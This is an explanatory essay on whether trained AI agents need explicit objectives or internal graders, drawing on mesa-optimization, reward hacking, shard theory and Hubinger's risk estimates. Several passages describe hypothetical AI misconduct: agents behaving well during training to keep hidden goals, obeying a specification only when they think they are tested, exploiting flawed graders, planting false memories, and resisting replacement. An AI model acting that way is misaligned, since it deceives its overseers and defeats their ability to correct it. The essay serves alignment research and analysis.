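# Whether a trained AI agent needs an explicit objective or an internal grader to be aligned

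## Objectives, graders and what training does to an agent

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act towards the ends its designers intend. The problem is most pressing for agents, which repeatedly observe their surroundings and choose actions, often for long stretches with nobody checking each step. Programmers usually train such an agent rather than write its behaviour line by line. They set up a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and a training procedure changes the weights until the network behaves well by some measure.

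Researchers disagree about what a trained agent needs in order to be aligned. Some think that somebody must write down the right objective, or that the finished agent must contain a part that scores its plans. Others deny one or both of these claims. The disagreement arises partly because people use "objective" and "reward" to mean several different things. These are easier to distinguish in a simple case.

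The usual simple example is an agent meant to produce diamonds. *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on the alignment theory website Arbital, poses the problem of describing a program that would create as much diamond as physically possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. The goal is deliberately simple, so that the remaining difficulties don't come from the vagueness of human values, which nobody can define precisely. A diamond is carbon in which each atom bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the entry scores a whole history of the universe by, roughly, the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded that way. One remaining difficulty is connecting this definition to the agent's own picture of the world, since the designers do not know in advance what that picture will look like.

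More modest diamond-collecting agents exist in the video game Minecraft, where players dig for materials and craft tools, and reaching a diamond takes a long chain of steps. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect Minecraft diamonds from scratch, with no human play to learn from. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presented DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, which learned to collect diamonds from recorded data alone, without playing the game during training. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

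### How reward changes a policy

An agent acts through its policy, the learned mapping from what it observes to what it does. The policy is typically a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each available action. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function returns a number, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more probable in similar situations.

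Suppose the diamond agent stands at a fork in a tunnel and goes left or right with equal probability. Left leads at once to a diamond and a reward of 1, right to nothing. To judge whether a result was good, many training methods compare it with a value function, an estimate of the future reward to expect from a state or action. Here the value function puts the fork at 0.5. Going left beats the estimate by 0.5, so training shifts the weights to make left more likely. Going right falls short by 0.5, and right becomes less likely. In symbols, let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in state $s$, let $v(s)$ be the value estimate, and let $R$ be the return, meaning the total reward that followed. The core of the update is

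$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(R - v(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The factor on the right is the direction to move the weights to make the chosen action more probable. The bracket determines how far to move them, and whether in that direction or the opposite one. The return usually discounts later rewards. DreamerV3 multiplies a reward by 0.997 for each step of delay, so a diamond a thousand steps away counts for about 5% as much as one available now.

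In this formula, the reward affects only the size and sign of a change to the weights. The procedure does not copy the reward function into the network. When training ends, the designers can delete the reward function, and a policy trained this way will act exactly as before. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, likewise note that once training has selected a network, the network's output no longer depends on the criterion used to select it.

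The training objective is the reward or loss function by which training adjusts the agent. Training increases reward and reduces loss, which might measure the mismatch between the action a network predicts and the one a human player took. An explicit objective is a criterion stored inside the agent that the agent uses to rank outcomes or plans. Every trained agent has had a training objective, but whether it also has an explicit objective depends on what its network learned to compute.

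Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that an agent trained on reward does not necessarily want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A Minecraft agent of that kind would choose a glitch that raised its reward counter over a real diamond. But the update above only makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, and for an agent that is mining, those situations involve tunnels and ore. Turner limits the claim to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without a model of the environment, and he grants that some agents could come to care about reward.

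Training on reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might go to the doors or to the red objects, because seeking either would have earned the same reward in training. An essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applies the same idea to rival predictions about the motives of future AIs, which range from a collection of context-dependent habits to an almost arbitrary long-term goal. An AI with any of these motives could score well in training, so nobody could identify its motives from the score alone.

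*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a toy game in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. In training, boxes outnumbered keys, so collecting keys was always useful. In the test, keys outnumbered boxes, and the agent competently went on collecting keys, though most of them no longer helped it earn reward. This behaviour doesn't show whether the network stored "get keys" as a goal or had only acquired a strong habit.

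### Agents that plan and agents that react

Some agents consider possible plans before they act. Such an agent needs a planner, which generates and revises plans, and a world model, which predicts what would follow from each one. In the standard picture, it also has an internal grader. A grader is any component that scores a plan, an action or an outcome. For example, the planner of a diamond agent might propose digging straight down, exploring a nearby cave, or going back for a better pickaxe. The world model predicts how each plan would turn out, and the grader estimates how many diamonds it would yield. The agent then carries out the plan with the highest score or has the planner try variations on it.

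Ngo and colleagues describe an example policy with a learned dynamics model, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, which predicts each state from the previous state and action, and a learned reward model, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, which predicts the reward in that state and serves as the grader. They use it to show that better prediction does not fix a bad grader. If the reward model gives glass the reward meant for diamond, a more accurate dynamics model will only help the agent collect glass more efficiently.

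A policy can also map observations directly to actions. For example, when ore comes into view, the network outputs "dig". It doesn't generate a list of candidate actions, so there is nothing to score. Such a policy can still be very capable, because training may have stored the results of much trial and error in its weights.

DreamerV3 combines the two designs. It has a world model, a policy called the actor and a value function called the critic. During training, the world model and the actor together produce imagined stretches of play 16 steps long. The system adds up the rewards that the world model predicts for those steps, uses the critic to estimate the rewards beyond them, and adjusts the actor with a version of the update above. The critic is therefore a grader during training. In the game itself, DreamerV3 samples its actions from the actor "without lookahead planning", as Hafner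 and colleagues put it. The world model still helps the agent interpret and remember what it sees, but the critic's score plays no part in choosing actions.

Dreamer 4 keeps this separation. Its world model first learns from video. The network then learns to predict what the recorded players did and what reward followed. In the last stage, reinforcement learning inside the world model improves the policy as scored by the learned reward model, with a penalty for straying too far from the policy learned from the recordings. The update at this stage uses only whether an imagined action turned out better or worse than the value function predicted, not by how much.

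The finished agent may still contain a grader. In Dreamer 4, the policy, the reward model and the value function are small output networks attached to one large shared network, which earlier training shaped to predict rewards as well as actions. The policy could in principle use the shared network's information about likely reward without calling the reward model, and a diagram of the components would not show whether it does. Ngo and colleagues define planning by what a network represents, regardless of its modules. On their definition, a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it represents outcomes it could influence, represents predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A single undivided network could meet these conditions, though they say it is an open question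 how far existing networks do.

### Three questions that come apart

The dispute involves three separate questions: whether the designers must specify an objective, whether the trained agent must contain a grader, and whether the agent must aim for a high score from that grader. People often argue about alignment as if a yes to the first question implied a yes to the other two.

On the first, designers who train a network always choose a training objective, so the question is whether that objective has to capture what they want. It does for Arbital's maximizer, which is built by writing down a definition of diamond and a program that acts on it. Any error in the definition carries over to the result. An agent can also learn only by imitation, as Dreamer 4's policy does before its last stage of training. That policy's loss measures how closely it matches what human players did. If the players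 were going after diamonds, a good copy will too, even though the loss doesn't define a diamond or reward finding one.

Specifying an objective does not put a grader in the agent. DreamerV3's designers supplied a reward for training, but the agent uses neither that reward nor the critic when it picks an action. Conversely, an agent trained by imitation might learn to compare plans internally because the people it copies do so. It would then contain a grader that no designer wrote.

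Suppose two agents make plans about diamonds, and each has a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. Both graders mistakenly give an enormous score to glass arranged in a certain pattern. One agent aims at the highest score it can get (Turner calls this a grader-optimizer), so it has a reason to make the glass pattern and to look for other flaws in the grader. The other agent aims at diamonds and uses the score as evidence of how many a plan will produce, so if it learns of the flaw, it has a reason to distrust the score. The two might behave identically when comparing ordinary plans. Whether the second kind of agent would stay distinct from the first as it grew more capable is one of the main points in dispute. An agent can also aim at a score without having an internal grader. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer expressly includes agents that neither represent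 reward internally nor search for it, so a purely reactive policy that always went for the reward counter would qualify.

An older approach divides the problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that captures what the designers want, and inner alignment means getting the trained agent to pursue that objective. Rewarding the diamond agent for anything that glitters would be an outer failure. It would be an inner failure if the agent learned to chase blue objects even though its training reward for diamonds was flawless. Hubinger and colleagues, who set out the distinction, define the inner problem for networks that themselves search for options that score well on a stored criterion, so their version assumes that the agent has such a criterion to compare with the training objective. Turner rejects the division and replaces it with a single question,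 how to grow good cognition inside the trained agent.

There are four main positions on these questions. The first is that alignment depends on specifying the right objective and getting the agent to adopt it. The second, held by Turner and others who share his outlook, is that an agent's learned values can guide its thinking towards things in the world without giving it a score to maximise. Third, some of their critics reply that any agent that plans must have something inside it that distinguishes better plans from worse ones, and that this is a grader, whatever it is called. The fourth is that an agent can reliably pursue a goal that is not stored anywhere inside it.

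## The case for specifying the right objective

According to the first position, an agent that meets many unfamiliar situations, as hard tasks require, does better if it can search through possible plans, and it needs a criterion for choosing among them. A capable agent will find the plans that do best by its criterion, and some of these will be very unlike anything in training. A slight error in the criterion that was harmless in training could then decide the outcome. The designers therefore have to choose the right criterion and make sure that the agent adopts it rather than another that also fits the training data.

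Most versions also rely on the often unstated assumption that a capable agent ends up with one unchanging criterion for everything it does. An agent with a different criterion for each kind of task could still do damage, but there would be no single objective to get right.

### How training could produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal algorithm, which can't be determined from behaviour alone. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because a person already compared possible designs. Image classifiers are generally similar, since the search for good weights happens during training and not when the finished network runs.

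Gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights, is an optimizer by this definition. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer and its criterion a mesa-objective ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training, not one that a programmer wrote. They compare this with evolution, while warning that the analogy doesn't hold in detail. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes. Plants do this with fixed responses, but humans make plans, which rarely aim at spreading their genes and sometimes include having no children.

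Whether training produces a search depends partly on the task. A network does not need search to play tic-tac-toe, because simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. Chess and Go have far too many positions for such rules, and the best programs of 2019 used a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues think that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search of its own.

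They put the reasoning into a small model. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a total budget of optimization $P$, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. The designers' training procedure can spend this budget on tuning habits, which it must divide among the $N$ situations. Or it can spend $f(x)$ of it on building a network that does $x$ bits of searching for itself, in whatever situation it meets. The best amount of internal search is then

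$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits of tuning, and each bit of internal search takes 20 of them. Putting everything into search gives 50 bits in every kind of situation. Putting everything into habits divides the 1,000 bits among the kinds of situation, so each gets 200 bits if there are 5 kinds and 10 bits if there are 100. With these numbers, search is better once there are more than 20 kinds of situation.

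Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable simplifications. Probably the most important is its assumption that each situation needs a completely different policy. A Minecraft agent that learns to dig in one cave can dig in the next, so training doesn't have to produce a separate policy for every situation, and habits can work in more situations than the formula implies. They also thought that habits were generally the better choice for the models of 2019, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it.

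Training also tends to favour networks that are simple to describe. The list of turns through one long maze may be longer than a general method for finding a path through any maze, so a training procedure with a strong enough bias toward short descriptions could produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze. But gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half a search algorithm may be useless. If every route to a mesa-optimizer passes through networks that perform badly, training may never reach it. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that learning to predict people could encourage search. People often plan, and a network that can model planning might reuse the same machinery to do its own. Keeping each system to a narrow task should make a mesa-optimizer less likely.

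Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser requires both a search and a stored objective. Ngo and colleagues' concept of "internally represented goals" is broader, since a network can plan towards a favoured set of outcomes without containing a function that gives each outcome a number. With this broader concept, the argument applies to more agents, but it is less clear what the designers would have to get right. Hubinger and colleagues assume that an agent that searches will pursue a coherent objective. They call this assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing one.

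### A goal that nobody put there

A designer might try to avoid the problem by building a system with no long-term goal. In Christiano's *Optimization and goals*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how such an attempt could fail. He imagines a robot that should take whichever action its user would approve of at that moment, with no thought for later consequences. It consists of two learned functions. At each step $t$, the function $A$ reads the agent's memory $s_t$ and picks an action. The function $S$ combines the memory with the latest observation $x_t$ and writes the next memory:

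$$a_t = A(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = S(s_t, x_t)$$

At each step, people record their approval of each possible action as a function $r_t$, and training adjusts $A$ and $S$ to maximise the total approval $\sum_t r_t(a_t)$. The function $A$ only maps the current memory to an action, so it cannot plan.

The problem starts in $S$. Memory is limited, so a good $S$ keeps what will be useful later. To choose which of two facts to forget, it might predict how much approval would follow in each case. Christiano expects that with enough training its rules of thumb would converge on rational choices about what to remember. These choices can't affect events during training, because the data record what earlier versions of the agent did. They can once the robot is in use, because the memory determines the action, which affects what the robot observes next.

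Suppose the system notices that it remembers a fact better after writing it down. $S$ could then store a false memory that the user asked for a note. The robot writes the note, loses some approval because nobody wanted one, and gains more later because it remembers the fact. In Christiano's deliberately absurd extreme, $S$ stores a false memory of a request to build another AI whose goal is to maximise the robot's future reward.

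This is a thought experiment about networks far more capable than any available when he wrote it. It also depends on the claim that rules of thumb converge on rational choice. If $S$ only learned habits such as keeping names and forgetting the weather, it would never produce the false memory. Long-term success was already part of the training objective, since training maximised approval summed over many steps. The designer left long-term success out of $A$ but needed it to teach $S$ what was worth remembering.

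That need makes the problem difficult to avoid. Christiano considers training $S$ only to make the memory useful at the very next step, but thinks it optimistic to expect such a memory to work over longer periods. He also considers having people approve each change to the memory, but engineers would then have to work out how the system should store its knowledge, which learning was supposed to make unnecessary. He expects a weak $S$ to have no goals and a powerful one to have them, but he can't tell whether goals would appear before or after human-level ability.

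### Whether small errors ruin everything

Even if capable agents have criteria, their designers need to be very precise only if small errors have large consequences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that they do, because human value has several dimensions and losing just one could make the future worthless. An AI that had learned everything about human pleasure except that people get bored might replay a single ideal experience for ever. An AI that left out consciousness might create a flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, examines this argument in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*.

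The general argument behind these examples goes by the name of extremal Goodhart, after the law that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. In ordinary Minecraft play, a diamond counter is a good guide to how many diamonds the player has. Among all the ways in which a very capable agent could make the counter rise, many would involve tampering with it. In general, let $U$ be what people want and $\hat U$ a slightly wrong version of it. The two may agree closely over the familiar range of options. If the agreement disappears entirely over the much larger range that a powerful agent can search, then knowing that an option is the best according to $\hat U$ reveals nothing about $U$:

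$$\mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \hat U \text{ is at its maximum}\,] \approx \mathbb{E}[\,U\,]$$

The right-hand side is the value of an option picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to anyone.

Carlsmith points out that this argument isn't conclusive, because someone would have to explain when and why $U$ and $\hat U$ stop agreeing. If they continued to rise together, even loosely, the option with the highest $\hat U$ could still be a good one. He also cites Katja Grace's remark that Yudkowsky's examples involve rather specific kinds of small difference. An AI with no concept of boredom is missing something large, and its failure doesn't show what would happen if it valued variety a little less than people do.

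People's values also differ, and Carlsmith asks why the argument doesn't apply to them. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of a perfect experience. Two utilitarians could disagree slightly about which kind of pleasure is best. If extreme optimization makes any difference in values disastrous, each of them should expect the other's ideal future to be nearly worthless, and should worry about small changes in their own values too. He thinks many people would do far better than that. A defender of the argument could accept the comparison and reply that nobody should have unlimited power. But the comparison does show that anyone who infers "worthless" from "not exactly right" alone must draw the same conclusion about nearly everybody.

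In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a roughly worthless world if it optimized for them extremely hard. But he denies that anyone needs to build such an AI. He would rather build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue than what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign", an AI with values so good that it could safely run the future without human correction.

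He thinks this aim tolerates more error because the motives that matter most apply to actions, not to the distant future. An AI with a strange concept of honesty needs only to refuse the dangerous deceptions it actually has a chance to commit. Similarly, image classifiers make mistakes on specially constructed pictures that wouldn't fool a person, but are still reliable enough for many uses.

Carlsmith concedes that this leaves serious problems. An AI with some long-term goals might look for the nearest plan that its prohibitions don't rule out. Strange motives also make it harder to predict what the AI will refuse in a new situation. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to turn down opportunities for power. Still, if he is right, an agent needs an exactly correct objective only if it optimizes long-term outcomes very hard. Designers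 could try to avoid building that kind of agent, unless capable agents tend to become like that anyway.

### Whether capable agents settle on one goal

An agent whose abilities all serve a single fixed goal is sometimes called a wrapper-mind, with the goal as an outer layer around skills such as playing chess or writing code. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist (2022) doubts that an advanced AI has to be built this way. To mine a diamond in Minecraft, a player needs an iron pickaxe, and so must first get iron. Reasoning from ends to means like this requires a goal for the task, but not a further, unchanging goal that decides which tasks to take on.

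Those who expect wrapper-minds reply that learned habits fail in new settings. Suppose a boy has learned to work hard at school and to avoid friends who want to talk about games. A pandemic closes the school, and he goes to live on a tropical island with a grandmother who bakes cakes and never scolds him. His habits don't cover distractions like cakes or the sound of the sea. With only habits, he has to wait for experience to teach him new ones, but if he knows that he wants to work hard, he can plan around likely distractions from the first day.

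Someone who dislikes spiders will still accept a bet to sleep in a haunted house if spiders never come to mind when she pictures the plan. If she knows that she wants to avoid spiders, she can check every plan for them.

Defenders of the wrapper-mind picture expect a maturing AI to study its own habits, work out what each one is for, and store the results as explicit goals. It would then resolve the conflicts between these goals and combine them into one function. They worry that designers could therefore train an AI to have good habits and still get an agent with a bad objective. A kind person might similarly start with separate habits of not killing, cheering people up and being a good friend, and end up a strict utilitarian who is willing to kill.

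Critics question whether the agent contains any planner, separate from the habits themselves, that could study the habits and take over from them. On their view, planning is a chain of habitual steps, each of which starts from the result of the last, much as a language model reads back each word it has written before writing the next. Thinking about an abandoned house may bring spiders to mind, and the old aversion then makes the person less inclined to follow the plan. The critics agree that the aversion won't help if spiders don't come to mind. But noticing that a plan involves spiders isn't enough to make her reject it. She also has to care, and they think she cares because of the same aversion that makes her step back from a real spider. Similarly, the boy adopts "work hard" as a conscious goal because dispositions he already has favour doing so.

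This is a good reply to the idea of a planner separate from habits, but a weaker one to the practical point, because a chain of habits that reliably looks for spiders in unfamiliar plans will do what an explicit goal was supposed to do. But neither the example of the boy nor that of the haunted house is a reason to expect just one goal. The boy could consciously pursue hard work during lessons and friendship at the weekend without trying to maximise any higher goal.

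Another argument for a single goal comes from training on many tasks. Suppose an AI has trained on thousands of games and can now win games it has never seen. It must have some way of producing a suitable goal for each new game, and defenders infer that it derives these goals from a general idea of winning. Critics suggest that it may only recognise familiar features. If every player has a gun and wears either red or blue, the AI may shoot at the other colour because that worked in similar games. If the game instead rewards standing still for thirty seconds, an agent with a general idea of winning would have to discover that by trying, just as an agent that only recognises familiar features would.

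The two hypotheses, that an agent has one fixed goal or many separate ones, can predict the same behaviour in ordinary conditions, and only an unusual opportunity would distinguish them. For example, hunger, thirst and fear of predators all help an animal to pass on its genes, so an animal that cares only about food, water and safety could behave like one whose single goal is genetic success. If both discovered that they could clone themselves, only the second would change its way of life.

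To argue that an agent would compile its many goals into one, defenders often appeal to coherence theorems, which connect consistent choices with maximising a single function. Critics answer that these theorems constrain what an agent chooses but don't show what is stored inside it. They also doubt that an agent with many values would want to compile them, since someone who values time with their family wouldn't spend years ranking every way to spend it. They argue that an AI that needed a successor could copy itself, which would be safer than giving a new agent a formula that might have left something out. Defenders grant that no human has finished compiling their values, but they expect a superintelligence to find it easy and to do it if the result is more effective. This is a forecast about agents unlike any that people have studied, and the examples of the boy and the spiders do little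 to support it.

### Specifying an objective without looking inside the agent

There is a weaker form of the position that needs no claim about searches, wrappers or stored goals. It divides alignment into reward specification and adequate policy learning. Reward specification means finding a function $J$ that scores whole policies, including what they would do in rare situations that never came up in training, such that every policy with a nearly optimal score is acceptable. Adequate policy learning means finding a policy whose score really is nearly optimal. If $J^*$ is the best possible score and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for error, the designers need to establish

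$$J(\pi) \ge J^* - \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \text{ is acceptable}$$

and then that the trained policy $\pi$ satisfies the condition on the left. In this scheme $J$ is a grader that belongs to the designers' side, and the agent needn't contain a copy of it.

Those who favour this version claim that the two steps together would be sufficient, not that they are necessary. A faithful computer emulation of a thoroughly decent person might be safe, even though nobody had written a scoring function and the person had many private aims. They agree with Turner that solving inner alignment, as usually described, is unnecessary, and they add that it wouldn't be sufficient. An AI could adopt the right objective and still decide to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal, having forgotten that people breathe it. A score for the whole policy would count this as a failure, whatever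 the AI was trying to do.

How a policy would score in situations that never occurred in training can't be predicted from its results there, so proponents hope to prove guarantees about the policy in a mathematical model of the world. How well such a proof applies to reality depends on the model's accuracy. If every event's probability in the model is within one percentage point of its real probability, then a policy with a 2% chance of catastrophe in the model has at most a 3% chance in reality. But these events include whole histories, and small errors can accumulate from step to step. For a task of 20,000 actions, such as Dreamer 4's diamond hunt, the simplest way to guarantee a total error below one percentage point would be to keep the error at each step below 0.00005 percentage points.

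Critics also expect some policies to exploit $J$ by doing harm that $J$ does not penalise. Proponents classify this as a failure of reward specification, so it doesn't refute their claim that both steps together would suffice, but it does show how much that claim requires of $J$. The weaker version avoids the doubtful predictions about the inner workings of capable agents, but it is hard to see how anyone would establish either of its premises for an agent acting in the open world.

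### Recent forms of the argument

Hubinger has since adopted looser definitions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as making sure models behave well for the right reasons, so that their good behaviour carries over to situations nobody can check. Neither description involves a search or a stored objective, so both also apply to systems that are not mesa-optimizers.

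Specifying an objective no longer requires a formula if the designers can look at what a model did and judge whether it was good. Hubinger thinks people manage this way with current models, most of which he considers fairly well aligned. The approach stops working when a model's actions are too complex for people to evaluate. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, similarly describes work on models that are not really superhuman as alignment "on easy mode".

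Hubinger lists three ways inner alignment could fail, and in early 2024 he assigned each a probability of catastrophe. He gave 5–10% to the possibility that scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself produce a misaligned agent. He has since lowered this to 1–5% because larger models trained this way have remained predictors. He gave 10–15% to another of the three, in which reinforcement learning accidentally selects a misaligned persona. Personas are the characters a model can play after learning from human writing.

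His highest figure, 20–25%, was for reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. The 2019 argument applies almost unchanged to these tasks. Hubinger thinks that they require an agent to pursue long-term goals coherently, so enough training on them is likely to create agents that do. Most of these agents would then have a reason to behave well during training, so that they keep their goals until deployment. Once an agent does this, rewarding good results no longer favors some goals over others, and its goals could be almost anything.

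When he wrote this in November 2025, he thought developers had done little training of this kind, and the argument was still mostly a prediction. nostalgebraist's objection also applies to it. An AI that runs a company for a year must keep to some aim for that year, but it might pursue a very different aim when it works for someone else. That would defeat the claim that it has one fixed goal for everything, but it would be less reassuring to people the company affects, because a year is long enough for a capable agent to gather money and influence and to resist being replaced.

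*What goals will AIs have?* leaves the outcome more open. It considers a hypothetical AI called Agent-3, trained around 2027 with large amounts of reinforcement learning and able to do the work of human research engineers. Agent-3 might follow its developers' written specification, what they intended, or a distorted version of either. It might instead pursue reward, or goals that merely correlated with reward in training. It could also combine several goals, either by trading them off against each other (a weighted compromise) or by pursuing different ones in different contexts (an if-else compromise).

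An AI that obeys its specification whenever it thinks it is being tested, and does something else the rest of the time, follows an if-else rule. One can always write such a rule as a single complicated function, so someone determined to defend fixed objectives could say that even this AI has one. But its designers would then need to get the conditions right as well as the goals.

The specification is a written document that other AI models consult when they score Agent-3's behaviour. *What goals will AIs have?* compares such documents to legal codes, which still leave room for dispute after centuries of refinement. An instruction to always be honest doesn't settle whether white lies or misleading true statements are acceptable. If a looser reading helps the AI finish its tasks and the graders don't penalise it, training will favour that reading. The AI could then sincerely follow a reading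 of the specification that its writers would reject.

Another argument is that training would push Agent-3 towards caring about reward itself. If it cares about anything else, there should be moments in training when caring about reward would have earned it more reward, and each one shifts its weights in that direction. But training is finite, and if such moments are rare enough, Agent-3 could finish with whichever goal it happened to learn first.

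## The case that values can guide an agent without a score to maximise

Turner thinks much of the difficulty described so far comes from a mistaken picture of motivation. In that picture, a capable agent looks for whatever plan gets the highest score from some grader, so the designers need a grader that never gives a bad plan a high score. In essays from 2022, he argues that nobody is likely to build such a grader and that an aligned agent doesn't need one. He denies that having values means trying to maximise a score, though he still expects capable agents to plan and agrees that an agent with bad values could kill everyone.

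### Two children

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been fooling about at school, and who could change what he cares about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, which would produce what Turner calls value-child. Or she could make him care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work and good behaviour, which would produce evaluation-child.

Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother. He uses it to imagine the consequences of each plan he thinks of and to give one mark for hard work and another for behaviour, then carries out the plan with the highest total. Value-child just drops a plan if he expects it to involve slacking.

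At first both boys study and behave, and their mother can't tell them apart. But she has a crush on the gym teacher, which makes her slightly overrate any plan that involves being near the gym. As evaluation-child gets cleverer, his model of her comes to include this bias, and he spends less time on his work and more around the teacher. Later he studies the model itself and finds that if he writes a strange string of symbols on an unused blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, it returns ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He does it, because a high rating is all he wants. Value-child could discover the same trick, but he would have no reason to use it, because he values hard work and scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work.

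In symbols, let $G(p)$ be the rating that the boy's model gives to plan $p$. Evaluation-child looks for

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} G(p)$$

over every plan he can think of. A plan with an undeserved high rating is as good to him as one that earned it, and the better he understands $G$, the more easily he can find one. Value-child can misjudge a plan too. But a misjudgement leaves him with less hard work than he expected, so he has no reason to go looking for one.

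Evaluation-child is a grader-optimizer, and Turner calls an agent like value-child a values-executor. They differ in what they are trying to achieve. A grader-optimizer need not tamper with anything outside its own head, and evaluation-child doesn't tamper with his real mother. Comparing plans doesn't make someone a grader-optimizer. A man who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is trying to have fun. He would be a grader-optimizer if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun.

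One could object that a rating is only a slightly inaccurate version of the real goal, and that any AI's values will be slightly inaccurate too. Turner replies by imagining two people, one fanatical about pink diamonds and the other about white ones. He thinks either would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. An AI that cared only about evaluations of diamond plans would not, because a high evaluation isn't a kind of diamond. This is a fair reply to the claim that any difference in goals is ruinous, but it depends on the difference he chose. Both fanatics know what a diamond is, whereas someone whose concept of diamond also covered glass might never make a real one.

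### Shards

Readers doubted that value-child could exist, or at least wanted to know how his mind would work. Turner's answer comes from shard theory, which he developed with Quintin Pope. Filan (2023), who interviewed Pope for a podcast, says the theory focuses on similarities between AI training and how people learn within a lifetime. He asks whether a superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimize one coherent goal or have "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Shard theorists expect something closer to the mishmash, at least at first.

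A shard is a learned influence on an agent's decisions that is active only in some situations. Turner's usual example is a liking for candy, which he imagines as a few thousand small rules built up by past rewards. One rule might make a person reach for candy when it is in the middle of their visual field. Another might make them salivate on hearing the word "candy" if they are at least slightly hungry. A third might make candy a subgoal in their planning when they are hungrier, their blood sugar is low and they have a half-formed plan that could lead to candy. This third rule shows how a crude influence could make use of sophisticated planning.

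Turner's first claim is that values like this don't have to be robust everywhere. The person would still like candy if the salivating rule disappeared, if it responded to "sweets" instead, or if its hunger threshold dropped from 20 to 14. Some changes do matter, and if flowers replaced candy in every rule, the person would eat flowers. But many slightly different sets of rules would amount to liking candy. Similarly, two pupils will probably both do well at school even if one cares a bit more about grades and practises exam tricks, while the other cares more about learning and forgets a quiz because she is reading about physics.

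An agent can have a value that fails badly in some situations and still act well if it stays out of them. Turner describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this about himself while he is elsewhere, he can avoid the house and try to change. A grader-optimizer searches for the plan its grader rates highest, so one badly overrated plan is enough to cause failure, however rarely that plan would come up by chance.

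His second claim is that values steer the search for plans and are not its target. His example is value-child's first day at school after the change. The boy's friends are talking about Fortnite, and his world model predicts that he will daydream about the video game in his maths lesson and learn less. Because he now cares about hard work, this prediction gets his attention and prompts a question about its cause. The world model traces it to the conversation, and his planner sets a subgoal of getting away. He asks one of his friends about problem three of the homework and starts to walk off. Most of this happens unconsciously. He never looks for the plan that would score highest for hard work. His concern for hard work affects which prediction gets his attention, what he asks about it and what he plans next.

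Turner thinks it makes no sense to talk of "maximising" a shard. The rules behind a person's liking for candy produce actions and subgoals, but they need not produce a number or even rank their outputs. If scientists searched for whatever made the relevant brain cells fire hardest, they would probably find a bizarre stimulus rather than a life full of candy, even though the person really does like candy. Still, something in value-child's head registers that one future contains less learning than another. Turner's sketch of a planning program also keeps a change to a plan only if its diamond shard responds more strongly. Critics say this makes the shard a grader.

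The third claim is about reflective agents, which can think about their own thinking. Deciding what to think about next is a decision like any other, so the agent's values steer that too. Suppose an agent that wants diamonds could spend the next hour improving its methods of making them, or searching every conceivable plan for the one that activates its diamond shard most strongly. It can predict that the wide search would probably turn up a plan that fools it. One such plan might require it to imagine, in detail, a hostile superintelligence that talks it into a bad decision. Being fooled would lead to few diamonds, so the agent works on its methods instead. Evaluation-child could make the same prediction, but he would treat it as a reason to search.

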